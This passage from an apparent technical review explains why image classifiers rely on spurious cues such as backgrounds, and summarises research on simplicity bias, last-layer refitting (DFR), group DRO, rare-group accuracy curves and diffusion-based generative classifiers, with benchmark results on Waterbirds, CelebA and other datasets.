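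One experiment isolated this effect in neural networks by using a dataset that contained two versions of every image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a misleading cue. The matching versions were then copied until they outnumbered the misleading ones ten to one. Because the copies were identical to images already in the dataset, they could not change the maximum-margin classifier, but networks trained on the copied data relied more on the cue. This is good evidence that proportions matter on their own, although the images were digits and small photographs with artificial cues.

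### The preference for simple features

Networks may also prefer a cue because it is simple. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in several bands needs more.

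One image test placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. The digit zero always appeared with a car and the digit one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Networks of four designs reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digit. Replacing the vehicle with one from the other class had no effect, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%.

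This result is hard to reconcile with the margin argument, because a classifier that used both halves would have a wider margin. But the margin results apply to linear classifiers, and neural networks may not behave the same way.

In that test the digit was a perfect cue, so the network had no errors that could teach it about vehicles. But the preference for the simple feature persisted in artificial data where that feature was right only 95% of the time and every complex feature was always right. Small networks used only the simple feature and classified about 95% of new points correctly, although using a complex feature would have allowed 100%. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens with ordinary photographs.

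Critics have questioned how simplicity bias is defined and how widely it applies. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, accept that the bias exists but point out that earlier studies had no general definition of a feature, and so relied on partly artificial images whose features were easy to define. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) says it remains unclear what makes features of natural images, such as a boat and its background, easy or hard to learn. It also proves that, under ERM, relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data. A network may therefore use a cue because it is informative, whether or not the cue is simple.

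### Core features with too little weight

A network may detect the bird in an image even if it ignores the bird when classifying the image. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by training networks with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds, then measuring their accuracy on ordinary test images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

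| Background in the training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the background removed, the networks trained on skewed data recognised birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. The network in the last row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned the correlation from Waterbirds, yet its accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as that of the network trained on the usual 95% data. Unfamiliar or cluttered backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy too, so a low worst-group score does not by itself prove that a network learned the correlation.

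#### Refitting the last layer

If the features are good and only their weights are wrong, it should be enough to refit the final linear classifier. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this in five steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the skewed training set.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Take all the validation images from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
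4. Fit a new linear classifier to the network's features for these images, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

On CelebA, each of the ten classifiers needs only 728 images, 182 from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
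|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| ERM with a refitted last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Refitting only the last layer does about as well as training the whole network with group DRO. Refitting on training images instead of held-out ones worked less well. This fits the explanation that networks memorise the rare training images, since a network's features may separate those images by details that do not occur in new ones.

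Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues then tested whether group DRO learns better features than ERM in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst group, against 68.8% for ERM. After they refitted the last layer of both networks, group DRO reached 90.0% and ERM 91.1%. On all six datasets, specialised training improved on ERM by at most one or two points after refitting. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore comes from the last layer. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that balancing the classifier helped with spurious correlations but balancing the features did not.

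#### Where the account stops holding

Waterbirds is weak evidence that ERM learns core features from skewed data, because the networks had already learned about birds from ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer of a pretrained network that had never trained on Waterbirds and reached 88.2%. A network trained on Waterbirds from random parameters reached only about 56% after refitting. On CelebA, pretraining made much less difference.

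Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining, on images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a refitted classifier could identify the object below it almost as well as a network trained on the object alone. When the match was perfect, this still worked if the lower half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but failed if it was a car or truck. ERM can therefore fail to learn the core feature when the cue is both perfect and much simpler, as it might be when positive and negative X-rays come from different sources.

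Refitting the last layer also did little for the chest drain problem. Izmailov and colleagues found that it often failed to substantially improve networks trained to detect collapsed lungs, which suggests that these networks already weighted their features well. If so, improving them further would require better features.

ImageNet-trained networks also tend to classify an image by texture when its texture and shape conflict. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues used followed shape only 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

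### Rare groups without a cue

Some groups are rare but don't contradict a correlation, as when a dataset has few photos of animals at night. In these cases, retraining the last layer can't help by reducing the model's reliance on a misleading cue, because there isn't one.

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 networks on each of six datasets to compare rare groups with and without a spurious cue. They varied the networks' design, learning rate, batch size and length of training. Three datasets, including versions of MetaShift and Waterbirds, had a spurious correlation. In the other three, one kind of image was rarer but made up the same share of every label. One of these had 1,200 photographs and 600 cartoons of the same kinds of object.

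Each network's accuracy on the rarer kind of image, plotted against its accuracy on the more common kind, fell close to a single curve in every dataset. In datasets without a spurious cue, the curve was gentle and became a straight line when both axes were rescaled with the inverse of the normal distribution function. Networks that did better on common images also tended to do better on rare ones. In datasets with a cue, the curve stayed bent after rescaling, and over part of the range, networks with higher accuracy on common images did worse on rare ones.

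A developer who has no group labels can rely more safely on average accuracy when rarity is the only problem, but it is hard to know when that is the case. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs, most tinted blue and a few green, with no correlation between tint and animal. Its accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test images were green. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and a difference between colour channels too subtle for a person looking at the images to notice.

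#### What the curve measures

The groups in this study are broader than those used elsewhere. In the MetaShift version, the rarer group is all outdoor photographs, both the common dogs and the rare cats. There are equal numbers of cats and dogs, with 88% of cats indoors and 88% of dogs outdoors, so 88% of indoor photographs show cats. If the test photographs follow the same pattern, a network that tends to predict "cat" will be more accurate indoors than outdoors, even if it ignores the background.

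The paper's theorem describes this effect, but it assumes that, once the label is known, the image contains no further information about the group. Backgrounds do contain such information, so the theorem cannot explain why networks use them.

Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Liang and colleagues changed only the correlation between group and label, keeping the test images, the number of training images and the size of each group fixed. The curve bent more as the correlation grew. But a bend does not measure how much harm rarity does, because they also found a curved relationship among three kinds of image with equal numbers of training examples.

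Training on equal numbers of images from each group may not produce equal accuracy either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, a network can do worse on one group simply because that group is more complex for the network.

### Learning what each class looks like

All the classifiers so far in this section are discriminative, meaning that they learn the probability of a label given an image, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier instead learns how probable an image is for each label, and chooses

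$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) classifies images with diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The method adds random noise to a photograph, and the model predicts that noise given each possible label in turn. The method then chooses the label with the smallest average prediction error.

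They compared this method with ERM on five benchmarks and chose all settings without group labels. The table shows the four image benchmarks. Camelyon contains tissue images, with the test images taken from a new hospital, and FMoW is the satellite data, grouped by region.

| Benchmark | Measure | ERM | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 50.5% | 69.4% |
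| Camelyon | New hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | Worst region, later years | 27.5% | 35.8% |

On the fifth benchmark, where models classify online comments as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

The size of the gain on Waterbirds depends on the comparison. All the classifiers started from random parameters, so ERM scored far below the roughly 70% that pretrained networks reach. But the generative classifier used a pretrained component to compress the images, and its accuracy fell to 61.7% with a simpler substitute. This was still nearly twice ERM's score, but well below the 92.9% of a pretrained network with a refitted last layer. On CelebA, sampling the two classes equally raised the discriminative network to 68.9%, half a point below the generative one, which is a difference of about one photograph if blond men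 were the worst group for both.

#### What this implies about the training objective

A discriminative network can reduce its loss on the common images almost to zero by using the background. Those images then produce hardly any gradient, so the network is left to learn mostly from the exceptions, which it can memorise. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so it continues to learn about the bird from the common images.

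Li, Kumar and Pathak checked this by measuring gradients on the comment data. The average gradient from common examples soon vanished in the discriminative model but persisted in the generative one. Training a model to predict both the text and its label did not help: its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for a model that predicted the label alone. A model of the same size that predicted the text given the label reached 61.4%, so the benefit does not come merely from learning more about the input. These checks used text, so they are only indirect evidence that the same mechanism explains the image results.

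A perfect generative model of the training images would include the link between birds and backgrounds, and Bayes' rule would turn it into the same label probabilities that a perfect discriminative model would give. The advantage of generative classifiers must therefore come from what imperfect models learn from limited data.

In an artificial example with a reliable core feature and a cue that is right 90% of the time, a simple generative classifier gave the cue almost no weight after 16 training examples, while a discriminative one gave it significant weight until it had seen thousands. When the core feature was four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and minority data.

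Generative classification is also slow. With 100 noise samples for each of two labels, classifying one photograph takes 200 passes through the network, while an ordinary classifier needs one.
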